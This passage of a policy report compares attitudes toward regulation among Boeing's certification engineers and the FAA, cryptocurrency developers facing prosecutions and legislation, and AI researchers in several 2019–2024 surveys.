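In 2021, the FAA surveyed its own sample of the unit, and 35% described concerns and experiences that suggested Boeing did not support their independence. Boeing also agreed that year to pay a $1.2 million fine to settle allegations of undue pressure on unit members at its South Carolina factory. In a list of achievements, Boeing (2025) reported that the share of members who could work without interference had risen again in a 2024 survey, but the list did not give the figure.

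### FAA staff and outside experts

The MITRE Corporation, a contractor, surveyed the FAA's aviation safety staff and produced a draft report in February 2020. Of those who responded, 43% said the FAA did not delegate certification work appropriately. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 54% said so, and 56% thought there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it was affecting safety. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) adds that employees thought managers cared more about helping the industry achieve its goals.

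Like the regulators in Beaudrie and colleagues' nanotechnology survey, FAA staff were critical of their own agency. FAA staff would gain work and authority if the agency delegated less, which may have influenced their answers.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which the Senate Commerce Committee describes as a response to the MAX crashes. The act required an independent review of companies that certify their own airliners. The resulting report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, came out in 2024. The reviewers examined seven surveys and more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, and conducted over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff.

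The panel found that Boeing had restructured its unit in ways that reduced opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings, which affect who loses work when the company cuts back. Managers who decided on pay and promotions might also investigate safety reports. Some employees told the panel that they had raised safety concerns and then not received an expected pay rise, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing responded that it strictly prohibits retaliation.

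These findings are better evidence of how retaliation could happen than of how common it is. Some interviewees may have been more guarded because Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand.

Boeing and its engineers' union, SPEEA, have disagreed over what counts as retaliation. In a press release, the union described an engineer in the certification unit who was appealing against a negative performance review (SPEEA, 2024). Boeing told him that his complaint did not meet the legal definition of interference or retaliation and closed the case. The union asked for Boeing's report to the FAA on the matter, and filed a charge with the federal labour board when the company refused.

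### Boeing's delegated powers in 2025 and 2026

Boeing kept its certification unit after the crashes, but the unit lost some of its powers. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production quality problems. Also in 2022, the agency renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years instead of the usual five, and in 2025 it granted another three.

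That September, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. Over eight months, they made similar findings about production quality, and in July 2026 the FAA (2026) let Boeing issue certificates for all aircraft of both types. This comparison was useful, but Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was watching and may have been more careful than usual.

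The FAA has also been relaxing the production limit it imposed after a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the limit has risen from 38 aircraft a month to 47.

The FAA has been more cautious about new designs. When it certified the MAX-7, the smallest version of the MAX, in August 2026, it said its staff had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors (FAA, 2026). This resembles the original plan for company-run units, in which the FAA would concentrate on the riskiest decisions.

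### Whether the crashes changed engineers' views

Boeing's surveys of its representatives measured pressure and fear, and the published results do not show whether engineers came to want stricter rules. The clearest change is in the company's own position. In 2009, Boeing told the FAA that manufacturers should ideally adopt safety management systems voluntarily, so that regulation would be unnecessary. These systems are formal procedures for finding and reducing risks, and Boeing expected them to improve its own safety only slightly. After the crashes, it expanded such a system across the company, and the 2020 law instructed the FAA to make these systems compulsory. Boeing employees interviewed by the expert panel were sceptical that the company's system would last.

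Many of the people closest to the work wanted tighter checks before the crashes. Authorised representatives raised problems with the MAX internally, and FAA employees' unions published their objections to a reorganisation of the agency's certification branch in February 2017. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, emailed the head of the 737 programme in June 2018 to warn that exhausted workers were bypassing established processes. He recommended stopping the production line. At a meeting the next month, Pierson said the military would stop in such circumstances. By his account, the programme head replied that the military is "not a profit-making organization". Pierson retired that August and testified publicly in December 2019. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he identified had contributed to either crash.

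Employees have since reported more problems, either because they are more willing to or because they have more to report. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024) records that submissions to the company's internal reporting channel rose by more than 500% in the first two months of 2024, compared with the same months of 2023. Boeing attributes the rise to its efforts to encourage reporting, but the accident on 5 January, when the panel blew off the MAX, may have prompted many of the reports.

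Other surveys of Boeing's workforce suggest that the pressure persists. Only 47% of respondents to a May 2024 survey answered favourably when asked whether their team kept up its standards despite schedule pressure, according to documents obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024). In a later survey described by Airways, 42% had confidence in senior leaders, and employees still found it hard to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Neither result is specific to authorised representatives.

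The engineers' union has also pushed for a larger role in safety. In an internal union memo, *Status report*, Plunkett and Anderson (2024) complained that Boeing had not meaningfully engaged with the union on safety despite multiple attempts. Unions have an interest in gaining influence, but the memo is hard to reconcile with the idea that engineers see safety programmes as a burden.

The crashes probably changed what engineers could safely say more than what they believed. The evidence is indirect, because nobody seems to have asked the same engineers about the rules before and after the crashes.

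### Immunity and trust in incident reporting

Regulators can also make it safer to speak up by promising not to punish people who report mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. They reported it under a new United programme that encouraged pilots to report safety problems without fear of punishment. United warned its other pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

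The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975 and offered limited immunity to people who used it. A year later, it handed the collection of reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots and removes their names. The FAA expected people to report more freely if it did not handle the reports itself. Under the current rules, a pilot who breaks a regulation and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident.

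Reiss and Mills (2017), in *The role of trust in the regulation of complex and high-risk industries*, examine the FAA's voluntary disclosure programmes for companies. They argue that cooperation between regulators and firms often depends on information flowing freely, which requires trust. Immunity removes one reason to stay silent, but only if people believe the regulator will honour it.

Boeing, the machinists' union and the FAA have a confidential, non-punitive reporting agreement in Washington state. The expert panel found that such agreements did not cover all of Boeing's sites and employees, and recommended extending them to every site. Wider coverage should help with honest mistakes, such as a mechanic failing to tighten a bolt.

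An authorised representative who reports a manager for interference needs a different kind of protection. The representative usually needs no forgiveness from the FAA, and the likely punishment is a poor performance review or a smaller pay rise from Boeing. Since the 2020 law, the FAA has assigned each member of Boeing's unit an FAA employee as a direct contact for raising concerns, but Boeing still decides the members' pay.

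## Cryptocurrency developers and objection to state authority

The disputes at Boeing are about who checks an aircraft and how freely they can do it. Everyone involved accepts that the government may refuse to approve one. Some cryptocurrency developers reject the equivalent power over their work. A cryptocurrency is digital money that people can send without a bank, because thousands of computers keep identical copies of a blockchain, a record of who owns what. Several people whose ideas led to cryptocurrency hoped that software would put money and messages beyond the reach of governments.

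### Four reasons to oppose a rule

Principled objection is the view that the state lacks the right or the competence to regulate a technology. Developers also oppose rules for more ordinary reasons, and it can be hard to tell which reason is behind a given objection. Suppose a government proposes requiring anyone who publishes a wallet, a program for storing and sending cryptocurrency, to record every user's name.

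| Objection | What a developer might say | What would end the objection |
|---|---|---|
| The state has no right to decide | People should be able to pay each other without identifying themselves | Dropping the rule |
| The state is not competent to decide | The agency doesn't understand how wallets work | Giving the decision to someone who does |
| The rule is badly written | The definition also covers apps that only display a balance | A better definition |
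| The rule is bad for business | Our customers will switch to a foreign wallet | Binding the foreign wallet too |

A company that opposes a rule because it fears losing customers may still argue for freedom, since that sounds better in a hearing. Its reaction to an amended proposal is more reliable evidence of its motive than its speeches. If the government exempts small firms and a small firm then stops objecting, its objection was probably commercial.

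Objections about the government's competence are especially hard to interpret. Amanda Tuminelli runs the DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for developers of decentralised finance (DeFi), financial services that run as software without a company in the middle. After a court hearing in 2026, she said the government "still does not understand the tech at issue", according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. That could be an argument against any government involvement, but her organisation also asks Congress for legislation, so she evidently thinks some officials can learn enough to write a good law.

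### The cypherpunk argument

The cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers and privacy advocates who came together in 1992, made the best-known case that the state has no right to decide. Their mailing list attracted people with varied politics. Some of them built tools such as anonymous email relays, while others mostly discussed what such tools would do to society, as Hack Curio's *Cypherpunks Write Code* describes. Eric Hughes, who founded the group with Timothy May and John Gilmore, set out its reasoning in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993). It has four premises:

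1. An open society needs privacy, which is the power to choose what to reveal about oneself.
2. Governments and companies will not provide privacy, so people must protect it themselves.
3. Encryption is a private act, so the state has no business regulating it.
4. A ban would fail anyway, because laws stop at borders and copies of software do not.

Hughes concluded that cypherpunks should write and publish the software without waiting for permission. His response to critics, recorded in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet, was "We don't much care if you approve of the software we write."

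May admitted that privacy can harm other people. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, written in 1988, he predicted that governments would cite national security, drug dealing and tax evasion to try to stop the technology, and he wrote that many of these concerns "will be valid". He expected people to trade national secrets and stolen goods. But he relied heavily on the claim that nobody could stop the technology, which doesn't show that privacy is worth these harms.

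Protecting privacy takes laws and cooperation as well as individual effort. Governments spy on citizens, but they also pass laws against opening other people's mail and selling their medical records. Hughes did not think individuals could manage alone. He wrote that privacy must be part of a social contract and that people have to deploy these systems together. Cooperation is also technically necessary, because an anonymous payment system with only one user cannot conceal who made a payment. Bitcoin Magazine's *Cypherpunks (Don't Just) Write Code* similarly argues, from within the field, that cypherpunks who want to change the world must do more than program.

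Encrypting a diary is plainly a private act, but running a system that moves strangers' money is less obviously so, even though both rely on code. American courts have treated software as partly speech and partly a functional tool. In a 2001 case about a program that unlocked DVDs, a federal appeals court in New York accepted that code is a form of speech but ruled that Congress could still restrict what the code does.

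The difficulty of enforcing a rule does not show that the state has no right to enforce it. Theft is still a crime even though governments fail to catch most bicycle thieves. The prediction was also too simple, because a state may be unable to delete a program from every computer but can still arrest its author or regulate the exchanges where people swap their coins for dollars.

### How varied the field is

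Researchers who have studied blockchain communities find less agreement than the manifestos suggest. In *What Was Bitcoin, What Will It Be?*, the communication scholar Lana Swartz (2018) identified two competing visions in how Bitcoin's early enthusiasts talked and wrote about it. In "digital metallism", Bitcoin is like gold, a scarce form of money whose value no government or central bank can dilute. In "infrastructural mutualism", it is a payment network that its users run together, so that no bank or card company can watch or block them.

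Believers in these visions would object to different rules. Someone who wants digital gold may care little whether an exchange checks passports, as long as nobody can create more coins, but someone who wants a private payment network would find the passport check intolerable. Both could call themselves opponents of state control yet disagree about a particular bill.

Ethereum, launched in 2015, is a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments. *Ideologies and Imaginaries in Blockchain Communities* (Ann Brody and Stéphane Couture, 2021), a qualitative study of the Ethereum community, found a wider mix of political ideas than the right-wing libertarianism that scholars often attribute to Bitcoin. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that later developers share the beliefs in the cypherpunk texts.

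For *Governance by Algorithms, Governance of Algorithms* (2023), Kelsie Nabben did ethnographic research in Gitcoin, a decentralised autonomous organisation that gives grants to open-source projects. Members of such organisations vote on shared funds and use software to carry out some of the decisions. Gitcoin used algorithms to detect people who created fake accounts to sway the distribution of money, but members still had to decide what counted as cheating and how strict the algorithms should be. Like the biologists at Asilomar, people who wanted to avoid outside control ended up writing and enforcing their own rules.

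No representative survey of cryptocurrency developers' views on regulation appears to exist, so it is unknown how common each view is. Such a survey would be hard to conduct because many developers use pseudonyms. A researcher could sample the accounts that contribute to public code, but one person may have several accounts, and the developers most worried about the state are probably the least likely to respond. Claims about what "crypto developers" want are therefore based on interviews, public statements and the organisations that speak for them.

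### Whether developers hold power over users

The cypherpunks saw code as protection from people with power, but the legal scholar Angela Walch (2019) argues in *In Code(rs) We Trust* that the people who write the code have power too. The leading developers of a public blockchain decide how its software will change. Users trust that software with their savings, though very few can check it. Walch compares these developers to fiduciaries such as trustees and company directors, whom the law requires to act carefully and loyally on behalf of others. She concludes that the law should consider treating the most influential developers as fiduciaries.

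Developers usually reply that they only make suggestions. They publish new versions of the software, often as unpaid volunteers, and users who dislike a change can keep the old version or copy the code and start a rival network. Developers also argue that if volunteers could lose their homes over a bug, many would stop contributing, and the software would become less safe. People who publish AI models for anyone to download make a similar argument.

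Ethereum's history supports both sides. In 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in an investment fund that ran on the network and drained about $50 million in ether, the network's currency. Developers wrote an update that reversed the theft, and most users adopted it. A minority refused on principle and kept the old network running as Ethereum Classic, which still exists. Users could therefore reject the update, but those who did ended up with a much smaller network and less valuable coins, and they had a choice only because a few developers had written the update.

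The developers' reply is harder to reconcile with what happened in 2018, when Bitcoin's developers learned of a bug that would have let someone create coins from nothing. They released a fix, but at first they publicly described only a less serious part of the problem, so that attackers would not exploit the rest before people updated. This was probably responsible, but it meant that users were accepting a change without knowing its full purpose, so their freedom to reject it did little to check the developers.

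A British case nearly tested Walch's idea. A company belonging to Craig Wright, who claimed to have invented Bitcoin, demanded that developers write code to restore its access to coins it said it had lost to hackers. In 2023 the Court of Appeal ruled that whether developers owe owners such a duty should go to trial. The question remained undecided because the case collapsed the next year, after another court found that Wright had not invented Bitcoin.

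Walch's argument is strong for a small group of developers who can push through an emergency change to a network holding billions of dollars, but weak for someone who corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation. It is hard to decide how much influence a developer must have for the argument to apply, and legislators have since run into the same problem.

### The Tornado Cash and Samourai Wallet prosecutions

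Walch writes about what developers owe their users, but the American government has prosecuted developers over harm users did to other people. Both main cases involve mixers, which hide where cryptocurrency came from.

Tornado Cash is a mixer on Ethereum. A user deposits a standard amount, such as 10 coins, into a shared pool and receives a secret code. To withdraw the coins later from a new account, the user proves that they hold a valid code without revealing which one. Everyone can see the deposits and withdrawals but not how they match. If 500 people have made the same deposit, an observer with no other information has a 1 in 500 chance of picking the right one. The mixer gives the same privacy to a North Korean hacker as to someone who doesn't want a shopkeeper to see their account balance.

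Tornado Cash's founders gave up the ability to change its core program in 2020, so nobody, including them, could block a criminal from using it. They continued to develop the website through which most people reached the program. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, because a program nobody can alter is not property it can sanction, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026).

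That ruling did not protect the people behind the program. Prosecutors charged one of the founders, Roman Storm, with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money transmitting business. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) describes the central question as whether developers of privacy software can be criminally liable for what third parties do with it. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm on the licensing charge, which carries up to five years in prison, and could not agree on the other two. He has asked the judge to acquit him. Prosecutors want to retry him on the undecided charges, and the judge has moved the retrial to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). A Dutch court had already convicted another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering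 in 2024.

Hughes was half right. Nobody could switch the program off, so it kept running while governments in two countries pursued its developers, who were much easier to reach.

Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, who founded the Bitcoin wallet Samourai Wallet, which had a mixing feature, pleaded guilty to operating an unlicensed money transmitting business. In November 2025 a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison and Hill to four. Prosecutors accused them of encouraging users to launder criminal proceeds, according to The Block's *Trump to review pardon for Samourai Wallet co-founder Keonne Rodriguez*. If the accusation is accurate, they did much more than publish code. Rodriguez said in court that he understood the seriousness of his crimes, but a defendant hoping for a lighter sentence has a strong incentive to say this, and he later sought a pardon. President Trump said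 in December 2025 that he would look at the case.

### The campaign to protect people who publish software

The legal argument is about who counts as a money transmitter. American law requires money transmitters, businesses that accept and pass on other people's money, to register, check customers' identities and report suspicious payments. A bank can do this because it holds the money and knows who its customers are. A developer who writes a "non-custodial" wallet or mixer never holds the money and may be unable to stop a payment.

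In a brief supporting Storm, the DeFi Education Fund argued that his conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute" developers whose code others misuse. This seems exaggerated, because the jury heard evidence about a website, a business and what Storm knew, and there would be no comparable evidence against most programmers. Soon after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said in a speech that merely writing code without ill intent is not a crime. But the speech does not bind future prosecutors, and a developer who also runs a website or takes a fee cannot easily tell how much involvement would be a crime.

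Campaigners want Congress to settle the matter through the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, which senators added to a larger bill. DeFi Education Fund's *New Senate Clarity Act Text Released* (2026) explains that, under the July draft, the act would prevent the government from classifying developers as money transmitters if they neither control nor hold users' money. Much of the industry supports this protection, but The Block reports that some law enforcement groups and Catholic leaders have warned that it could hinder investigations and weaken safeguards against human trafficking.

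Some developers have given money to the campaign. An Ethereum developer who had himself been arrested in Turkey raised his donation to Storm to $500,000, Protos reported. More than 7,200 people had signed a petition for the Samourai founders by December 2025, according to Protos' *The three people who could really get Samourai devs pardoned*. But anyone could sign the petition, so it is weak evidence of developers' views.

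### From avoiding regulation to asking for it

The cryptocurrency movement once hoped to make governments irrelevant, but the industry now has one of the largest lobbying operations in Washington. PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026) describes the industry as having spent years "begging" for clear rules. The industry's first big success was the GENIUS Act of July 2025, which regulates stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that companies promise to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar.

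The act nearly failed in May 2025, when it lost a procedural vote in the Senate by 48 to 49, short of the 60 votes it needed. Democrats' growing concern about the Trump family's cryptocurrency businesses caused the defeat, according to American Banker's *Stablecoin bill fails procedural vote as Democrats back out*. By June, enough Democrats supported the act. Under it, companies that issue stablecoins need a licence, must hold a dollar in safe assets for every dollar they issue, and must publish what those assets are. The act was a major legislative victory for the industry, but it also requires issuers to be able to freeze customers' coins when a court orders it, a power that May and Hughes wanted to make impossible.

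The industry's larger goal is the CLARITY Act, which would divide responsibility for cryptocurrency between the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The SEC's existing rules require a company that sells shares to tell investors a great deal about itself. The industry says those rules do not suit coins that have no company behind them. The bill would create a separate category, with its own disclosure rules, for coins whose value depends on "entrepreneurial or managerial efforts", according to the Office of Senator Lummis' *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity Act*.

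Asking for this law is different from wanting strict regulation. In *The Big Crypto Whiff*, Davis-Diver (2026) describes the bill as special treatment that would let the industry skirt securities law. The Shadow SEC (2026) called for the bill's rejection on Columbia Law School's blog and criticised its ethics rules for officials who own cryptocurrency. Those rules would expire in January 2029 and cap the civil penalty for a breach at $500,000, even on a deal worth many millions. Supporters can fairly answer that a company currently has to guess which agency's rules apply to it. Critics and supporters are probably each right about different parts of the 635-page bill.

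The House passed its version in July 2025 by 294 votes to 134. Long (2026) reported for Reuters that banks opposed the bill in the Senate because they feared that if crypto companies could offer rewards on stablecoins, customers would move their deposits into them. The dispute was commercial on both sides and did not involve developers' principles.

In September 2026, Republican senators rewrote parts of the bill to win over Democrats. One change would require trading software presented as decentralised to register with the CFTC if someone can control it or materially alter how it works, according to The Block's *Senate Republicans unveil revised crypto bill ahead of key Clarity Act vote* (2026). This is close to Walch's position that people who control a system should answer for it. The final text also changed the protection for developers, as Ng (2026) notes in *US Republicans Release Final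 CLARITY Act Text*.

Despite the concessions, the Senate voted 49 to 50 on 15 September against taking up the bill, which again needed 60 votes, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Votes 119th Congress* (2026). No Democrat supported it, and three Republicans opposed it over its possible effect on lending by community banks. The Senate had not voted on it again by 1 December. The bill will die if it does not pass by 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. In *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, Daodu (2026) thinks it is unlikely to pass. House Democrats are reportedly discussing a broader bill of their own.

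### Changed minds or different voices

Developers who once rejected the state's authority may have come to accept it. Or they may still reject it, while companies and investors have become more vocal. Newcomers who never shared the cypherpunks' views may also have changed the field's average opinion.

The cryptocurrency industry's campaign spending reflects the interests of companies and investors, and the views of unpaid programmers have almost no influence on it. Davis-Diver reports that the industry had spent $206 million on the 2026 elections by mid-September, compared with $133 million on congressional races in the previous cycle. In 2024, most of the money in the industry's main campaign fund came from the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. An exchange could never ignore the state, because it holds customers' money, needs bank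 accounts and has an address where officials can deliver a lawsuit. It also gains from a law that settles what it may sell.

Companies and developers have also clashed openly. In October 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the exchange FTX, suggested that websites giving Americans access to decentralised trading might need a licence. Supporters of decentralised finance accused him of giving up their freedom in exchange for rules that suited his company. The proposal ended when FTX collapsed in a huge fraud a few weeks later, but companies and developers still had conflicting interests.

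Some of the apparent change may be in tactics rather than beliefs. A law that stops prosecutors from treating programmers as banks would limit the state's power, so a cypherpunk could lobby for it while giving up only the hope that code alone would be enough. The early movement was also less hostile to legal methods than its manifestos imply. John Gilmore also helped found the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that in the 1990s supported a mathematician's lawsuit against government controls on publishing encryption code.

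The best-supported explanation for the shift in attitudes is that new voices replaced the old ones, although nobody has followed the same developers long enough to rule out that they changed their minds. Many of their arguments survive in public mailing lists, so a researcher could compare what individual contributors wrote in 2013 with what they write now. The next Congress may provide another test. Exchanges could accept a law that settles which agency regulates them but does nothing for developers who write mixers. If Democrats propose such a law, the exchanges will have to decide whether to oppose it until it also helps developers.

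## Surveys of AI researchers: how many support rules and what predicts it

AI researchers have answered far more surveys about their field than cryptocurrency developers have. In most of them, a majority of those who replied wanted more safety work or some kind of rule for AI companies. Fewer, about four in ten, supported immediately regulating one hypothetical kind of AI. What makes a researcher support rules is less clear, because most of the surveys covered predictors of worry or optimism about AI instead.

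### Who answers the surveys

A team at University College London (UCL) ran what it believes is the largest of these surveys, described in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers share work before journals review it. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire.

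| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

So few of the invited researchers are in the results that supporters of regulation could easily have replied at twice the rate of opponents. In the hypothetical field of 10,000 engineers, that imbalance made 40% support appear as 57%. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

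The sample probably includes few of the people who build the most capable systems, since 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. About 81% were men. The survey was only in English. Of the respondents who named a country, 25% worked in the United States and 8% in China.

Two other teams surveyed AI researchers in 2024 and asked more directly about government. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May survey of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in one journal. It asked about AI with "subjective experience", meaning AI that can perceive or feel things from its own point of view. The invitation offered $50 and mentioned only that the survey was about AI, so views on machine consciousness could not affect who opened it. Only 6.2% of those who received the email took part.

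Between August and October, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States who had written for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences. Some of the conferences covered business, policy or ethics, so this group is less technical than those in the other surveys. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the experts' answers without adjusting them to match the profession as a whole, because nobody knows its make-up.

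The three surveys took place within six months of one another, so changes in opinion probably explain little of the difference between their results. But AI has advanced a great deal since 2024, and researchers might answer differently now.

An older survey had a higher response rate, 17%. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 authors from two leading machine learning conferences in September and October 2019, and 524 responded. They found that respondents were less prominent than non-respondents, judging by their publications and citations, and more likely to work in universities.

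### How many support rules

The table gives the measures closest to a rule or safety commitment in these four surveys.

| What researchers supported | Who would act | Share in favour | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| More worried that the US government will regulate AI too little than too much | Government | 56% | McClain and colleagues |
| AI companies need creators' permission, or must let them opt out, before training on public text and images | Not stated | More than 65% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
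| People who create AI systems are held responsible for their real-world impacts | Not stated | About two-thirds | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| Governments regulate AI with subjective experience now | Government | 41% | Dreksler and colleagues |
| Developers start putting safeguards in place now for AI with subjective experience | Developers | 68% | Dreksler and colleagues |
| Machine learning institutions review research that might do harm before publication | Research institutions | 59% | Zhang and colleagues |
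| AI safety has higher priority than at present | Not stated | 68% | Zhang and colleagues |

The first result is good evidence that American AI experts are not as hostile to regulation as technology founders are reputed to be. Another 21% were unsure, which leaves about 23% who worried more about too much regulation. But respondents were judging what they expected the government to do, so a researcher who wanted only a light disclosure law could still choose "not far enough" if they expected Congress to pass nothing.

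In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the same Pew report, 53% of these experts had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. These experts resemble the distrustful citizens in Aghion and colleagues' study, who wanted more state control despite doubting officials.

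Researchers may prefer a regulator that resembles a scientific body. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how much they would trust different organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations averaged above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74, while the American and Chinese governments scored relatively low. American biologists in the 1970s likewise turned to the National Institutes of Health, whose staff and advisers they knew, before any other part of government.

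Support for state action was weakest in Dreksler and colleagues' survey, where 41% wanted governments to act now to regulate AI with subjective experience and 40% did not. Each respondent saw only half of the statements about governance, so this result comes from about 250 answers and has a margin of error of about six points. The typical respondent put the chance that such AI already existed at 1%, which may explain why many saw no need for a law yet. Most of the disagreement was about timing, since 78% disagreed that governments should never regulate this kind of AI.

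Support was 27 points higher for developers introducing their own safeguards now than for governments regulating now. Life scientists in 2007 also preferred measures that left the judgement to researchers. The two AI statements are not perfectly comparable because the one about safeguards did not specify which risks they would address, and people agree more easily to an unspecified precaution than to a law.

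The question about training data described a more concrete rule. Among academic researchers, 47% thought companies should train AI on text and images only with the creator's explicit permission, compared with 37% of the British public in a separate survey. The gap comes mostly from "don't know" answers, which 25% of the public and 5% of researchers gave. Without those answers, about half of each group wanted explicit permission.

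A rule that binds AI companies places little burden on most university researchers. Nanoscientists were also slightly more in favor of regulating commercial research than academic research. But self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, because 43% of AI researchers in industry wanted the same rule for AI companies.

"Held responsible" is vaguer, since some respondents may have been thinking of legal liability and others of moral blame. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, notes that the public and researchers disagree about who should make sure AI is used safely. It also found that researchers wanted public involvement "downstream, not upstream", meaning once a technology is in use rather than when scientists are deciding what to build. The biologists at Asilomar made a similar distinction when they kept the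 ethics of altering human genes off their agenda.

Zhang and colleagues asked what researchers would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. About 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. These are only stated intentions, and they concern one extreme case. While 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on such weapons, only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics.

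### The dispute over extinction

Katja Grace, co-founder of the research organisation AI Impacts, has led a separate series of surveys that mainly ask researchers for forecasts. TIME's *Katja Grace* reports that the more than 2,700 researchers in her 2023 survey held widely varying views but "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". Complete agreement is implausible, given that 68% of Zhang and colleagues' respondents wanted safety to have a higher priority. A researcher could also want more safety research and still oppose every proposed law.

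The survey is better known for asking how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this question treats researchers as if their expertise let them see the future, excludes other concerns, and hides how diverse and uncertain researchers' opinions are. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

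The objection about expertise is reasonable, because knowing how to train a neural network does not qualify someone to predict what governments, armies and companies will do with it. But a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance is expressing uncertainty about whether it will happen, and the range of answers shows how far researchers disagree.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk. The team presents this result as a corrective to the attention that long-term dangers receive.

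This question records only a person's greatest worry, so someone who thinks that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction but is certain to spread misinformation might well name misinformation. The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team divided the answers. Separate categories cover alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together, the five categories make up to 12%, or somewhat less if the team placed some answers in more than one category. On that count, fears about losing control of AI are about as common as fears of malicious use.

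The two surveys are therefore compatible, since many researchers could consider extinction possible while few consider it their main concern. Researchers might support safety rules whatever their main concern, although they would probably want different ones. Those worried about fraud might want companies to label AI-generated video, while those worried about extinction might want a limit on how capable a system can be.

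### Perceived risk

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked respondents to weigh AI's benefits against its risks. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% thought they were roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. These answers are a poor guide to demand for rules because they do not show how large each respondent thought the risks were. Someone who expects enormous risks and equally enormous benefits would give the same answer as someone who expects little of either.

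Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) avoided this problem by measuring perceived risks and benefits separately. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists (an 8% response rate) and sorted them and a sample of the public into five profiles, according to O'Donovan and colleagues.

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
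| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists was thus both worried and enthusiastic. Among nanoscientists, perceived risk predicted support for regulation, but overall perceived benefit did not. If the same is true of AI, these scientists should be about as willing to accept rules as colleagues who see the same risks but few benefits.

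Comparisons between researchers and the public are consistent with this. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022), a dissertation that appears to use the same survey, found that the two groups perceived similar levels of risk, although the scientists saw more benefit. In Pew's surveys, 47% of experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned about AI, but similar shares, 56% of experts and about 60% of the public, worried about too little regulation.

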